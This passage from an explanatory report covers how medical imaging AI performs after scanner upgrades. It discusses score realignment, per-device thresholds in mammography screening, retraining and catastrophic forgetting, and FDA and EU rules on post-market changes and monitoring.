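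About 250 unlabelled mammography cases were enough to restore the balance, and results were close to their best with 500 new cases and 1,000 reference cases. A model that flags few people needs more cases. If the threshold for flagging the top 10% is set using 250 cases, chance alone could put the true share of flagged cases between about 6% and 14%. With 1,000 cases, the range is about 8% to 12%.

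UPA can also run continuously. In a simulation with 250 cases a week, the program refitted the correction for each scanner every week, using images from the previous two weeks. In the image-sharpening experiment described earlier, the balance soon recovered. The full correction arrives in the third week after an update, because the refit uses only old images in the first week and half old and half new images in the second.

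Several of the researchers worked at Kheiron, which had a commercial interest in showing that software can correct such shifts automatically. The code and the models' scores are public, but the raw images from the screening centres are not. The software update was simulated, and the mammography model was a research network, so the study doesn't show how Kheiron's product, Mia, would have performed with UPA after a real upgrade.

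The same idea can be used to set a single cut-off. In Flemish breast screening, researchers calculated breast density percentiles separately for Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Removing breast density distribution discrepancies pays off*. As a result, the selection of women by density depended less on which machine had imaged them.

### Sicker patients and vanishing flags

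Correcting scores by percentile assumes that the new patients are about as ill as the old ones. Suppose a model used to flag 100 of every 1,000 patients. The clinic then starts to receive sicker patients, and the model, working correctly, flags 150. UPA corrects the rise as if the scanner had caused it, bringing the share back to 10%. This removes the lowest-scoring third of the flags, where early or subtle disease is likely to be.

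For example, in their liver study, Pritha and colleagues trained a network on data from two scanners. They then set its threshold on data from a third so that the share of patients flagged for cirrhosis matched the share with cirrhosis in the training data. The table compares the network's accuracy with that threshold, the default of 0.5, and a threshold tuned using the diagnoses of the third scanner's patients.

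| New scanner | Cirrhosis in training data | Cirrhosis on new scanner | Default threshold | Matched share | Tuned on diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philips | 59% | 38% | 61.8% | 54.1% | 64.3% |
| Siemens Skyra | 43% | 61% | 39.1% | 57.4% | 73.9% |
| Siemens Aera | 52% | 52% | 47.9% | 67.1% | 71.2% |

Matching came close to the result with known diagnoses on the Aera, where the two shares of cirrhosis agreed. On the Skyra, it beat the default threshold, which was no better than flagging nobody, but fell far short of the result with known diagnoses. On the Philips, it made the model flag far too many people and perform worse.

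Before using UPA, a hospital therefore has to check whether its patients have changed. It can compare their ages, reasons for referral and share of first visits before and after the shift, along with the rate at which human readers find disease. It can also check the scores from other devices at the same site, which would rise too if the patients were sicker. A jump in scores on the day of an upgrade suggests that the device is the cause, and rescoring the same raw measurements with both software versions can show whether it is. The procedure described earlier for identifying the type of shift can add evidence.

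Roschewitz and colleagues advise against applying UPA automatically when the cause of a shift is unclear, and they suggest waiting a few days so that a person can investigate. If the new prevalence is known, the program can first resample the reference set to match it, as in the procedure for naming a shift.

Charts need to keep tracking the raw scores after the correction. Aligned scores match the reference set by design, so a chart of them would stay flat even if another upgrade or outbreak shifted the raw scores.

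### Device-specific thresholds in St. Gallen

A hospital with enough known diagnoses can set a separate threshold for each device, as Kheiron did for the two software versions in Aberdeen. Blum and colleagues measured the effect for ProFound AI on the 22,673 mammograms from the Swiss canton of St. Gallen described earlier, choosing thresholds that maximised Youden's index. For all machines together, the best threshold was 23.

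| Machine | Own threshold | Flagged at 23 | Flagged at own threshold | Cancers missed at 23 | Cancers missed at own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 37 | 23.5% | 12.9% | 2 of 62 | 4 of 62 |
| Philips | 16 | 5.0% | 8.4% | 12 of 33 | 8 of 33 |
| GE | 30 | 22.7% | 17.2% | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| All | | 18.6% | 12.7% | 16 of 115 | 14 of 115 |

The table includes only cancers that the radiologists had found at screening. The clearest gain was in workload, since the separate thresholds removed about 1,300 flags, nearly a third of the total. Specificity rose from 81.8% to 87.7%. The difference of two cancers could easily be due to chance.

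The Philips results remained poor. The product's sensitivity on those machines, counting both screen-detected cancers and those that appeared within a year of screening, rose from 65.7% to 77.1%, but the radiologists had reached 94.3%. The median score for screen-detected cancers was 28 on Philips images and about 75 on images from the other machines. Blum and colleagues conclude that a programme may have to stop using the AI on such a device. They suspect that the product was trained on too few Philips images. According to an executive of its maker, iCAD, most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

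These figures probably overstate how well the separate thresholds work, because the researchers chose and tested them on the same women. The GE threshold is based on only 21 cancers and the Philips one on 35. Separate thresholds also complicate radiologists' work. A score of 20 is flagged on a Philips image but not on a GE image, so a radiologist who reads both may misjudge it. Mapping the scores onto one scale, as UPA does, would avoid that confusion but not the weak results.

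A hospital can't borrow such thresholds from another product. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, tested three AI systems on Swedish mammograms from GE and Philips machines. With thresholds set on GE images, the systems flagged more women on Philips images. They detected 11% to 33% more cancers, but false positives rose by 63% to 442%. With thresholds set on Philips images, the systems detected 13% to 33% fewer cancers on GE images. These systems thus gave Philips images relatively high scores, the reverse of the pattern in St. Gallen.

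The cases used to set a threshold also have to resemble the current ones. A service with too few recent cancers might combine images from different years. When Schurz and colleagues set thresholds using recent cancers and older images of healthy women, false positives on a representative sample rose by 87% to 130%. With older cancers and recent images of healthy women, false positives changed by −13% to +6%. The researchers attribute the distortion mainly to differences in machines and software between the years.

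### Retraining and the old device

When a model ranks patients from a new device badly, changing the threshold won't help, and its developers may have to retrain it. In the liver study, a network ranked patients better when its training data included scans from the scanner used on them. Training on a variety of scanners also helps with future devices. Amirian and colleagues found that tissue classification of the CT phantom on an unfamiliar scanner improved as the number of scanners in training rose from one to 12.

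Training only on data from the new device can make a model fail on the old one, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. In the example of the tumour detector that uses only brightness, the new scanner raised the brightness of healthy tissue from about 120 to 140 and of tumours from 140 to 160. A model retrained only on the new images would learn to flag spots above 150, so it would miss every tumour on the old scanner.

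Training on images from both scanners is the usual remedy, but it can't fix this detector, because a reading of 140 means a tumour on one scanner and healthy tissue on the other. A network that receives the whole image can tell the two cases apart by using traces the scanner leaves in the image. If the disease is more common on one scanner than on the other, those traces also become a shortcut for predicting disease, so the developers have to monitor how common the disease is in the images from each scanner.

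In *Robust by Design*, Daouk, Becker and colleagues (2026) propose a safeguard for repeated retraining. Their program classifies images of kidney filtering units from patients with lupus. It adds a new image to the training data only if the image resembles the old ones and the model classifies it with high confidence, and it labels the image with the model's answer. It accepts the retrained model if AUC, accuracy, sensitivity and specificity on a fixed test set each fall by no more than 5% of their original value.

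In five trials, each with one added image, AUC and accuracy stayed almost the same, but sensitivity fell by 2.5% to 4.4% of its original value, from about 63% to 60% or 61%. A single image could hardly have caused this, so the drop probably came from random variation in training. All five versions passed. If a team compared each version only with the one before it, ten successive losses of 4% could each pass and together reduce sensitivity from 63% to 42%.

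The scheme also works poorly for a new scanner because it rejects images that look unfamiliar, which are the ones the model needs to learn from. Daouk and colleagues acknowledge that it may exclude unusual cases. If it admitted an image that the model had classified confidently but wrongly, it would train the model on the mistake. Images from a new device therefore need expert labels.

Developers also need separate test results for each device. Pritha and colleagues deliberately corrupted 10% to 50% of one scanner's examinations in 24 different ways. The share of correctly ordered patient pairs changed by at most 1.3 percentage points when every scanner contributed to both training and testing, but fell by up to 9 points when the corrupted scanner was absent from training. A team that retrains with a new scanner's images can therefore also train a version without them and investigate any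 large gap between the two versions' results.

### Changes the FDA allows without a new review

A hospital usually can't retrain a commercial model, and the manufacturer needs a regulator's permission to make significant changes. In the United States, the manufacturer can get that permission in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in final form in August 2025. The agency reviews the plan together with the product, and the manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

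A predetermined change control plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and install them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The previous edition of the FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), lists changes that may be suitable, including retraining on new data and accepting the same kind of input from other makes, models or versions of an imaging system. Drift in the data can trigger retraining.

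For a mammography product, a plan could name a new software version of an X-ray unit and require a minimum sensitivity and specificity on images from it. If the retrained model doesn't meet these minimums and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer has to record the failure and not implement the change. The 2024 edition also recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the most recent earlier version, which would reveal a series of small losses in performance.

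A plan may allow different settings at different hospitals, such as local thresholds, if it states which conditions justify them. It may also allow automatic updates, for which the FDA suggests fixed limits. UPA would count as an automatic update, and Roschewitz and colleagues accept that a manufacturer would have to agree its use with regulators and provide human oversight. Changes made under the plan must keep the product within its intended use. A significant change that falls outside the plan or doesn't follow its methods will probably need a new application.

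These plans govern what the maker of an AI system may do. They don't require scanner makers to warn anyone about an upgrade, and an AI maker that never learns of a scanner's new software version can't use its plan to respond.

The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use has been a draft since January 2025. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Other countries are adopting change plans too. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has published final guidance on these plans for medical software in general, and Australia has issued a draft, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*.

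### Monitoring duties in the EU

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation already requires makers of medical AI to monitor their products. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* (Ardic and Dinc, 2026) describes this duty as continuous surveillance after a product reaches the market, with further clinical follow-up where the risk warrants it. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act adds requirements on data governance, record keeping, transparency and human oversight.

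Article 72 of the Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system, such as hospitals, to monitor it according to its instructions. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. The Act also has a counterpart to the American plans. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment don't count as a substantial modification, so they don't require a new assessment.

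The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The later date is for AI in products, including most diagnostic software, that already need an outside assessment under other EU laws. Until then, a European hospital whose model goes wrong after a scanner upgrade has to rely on the device rules and its contract with the supplier.
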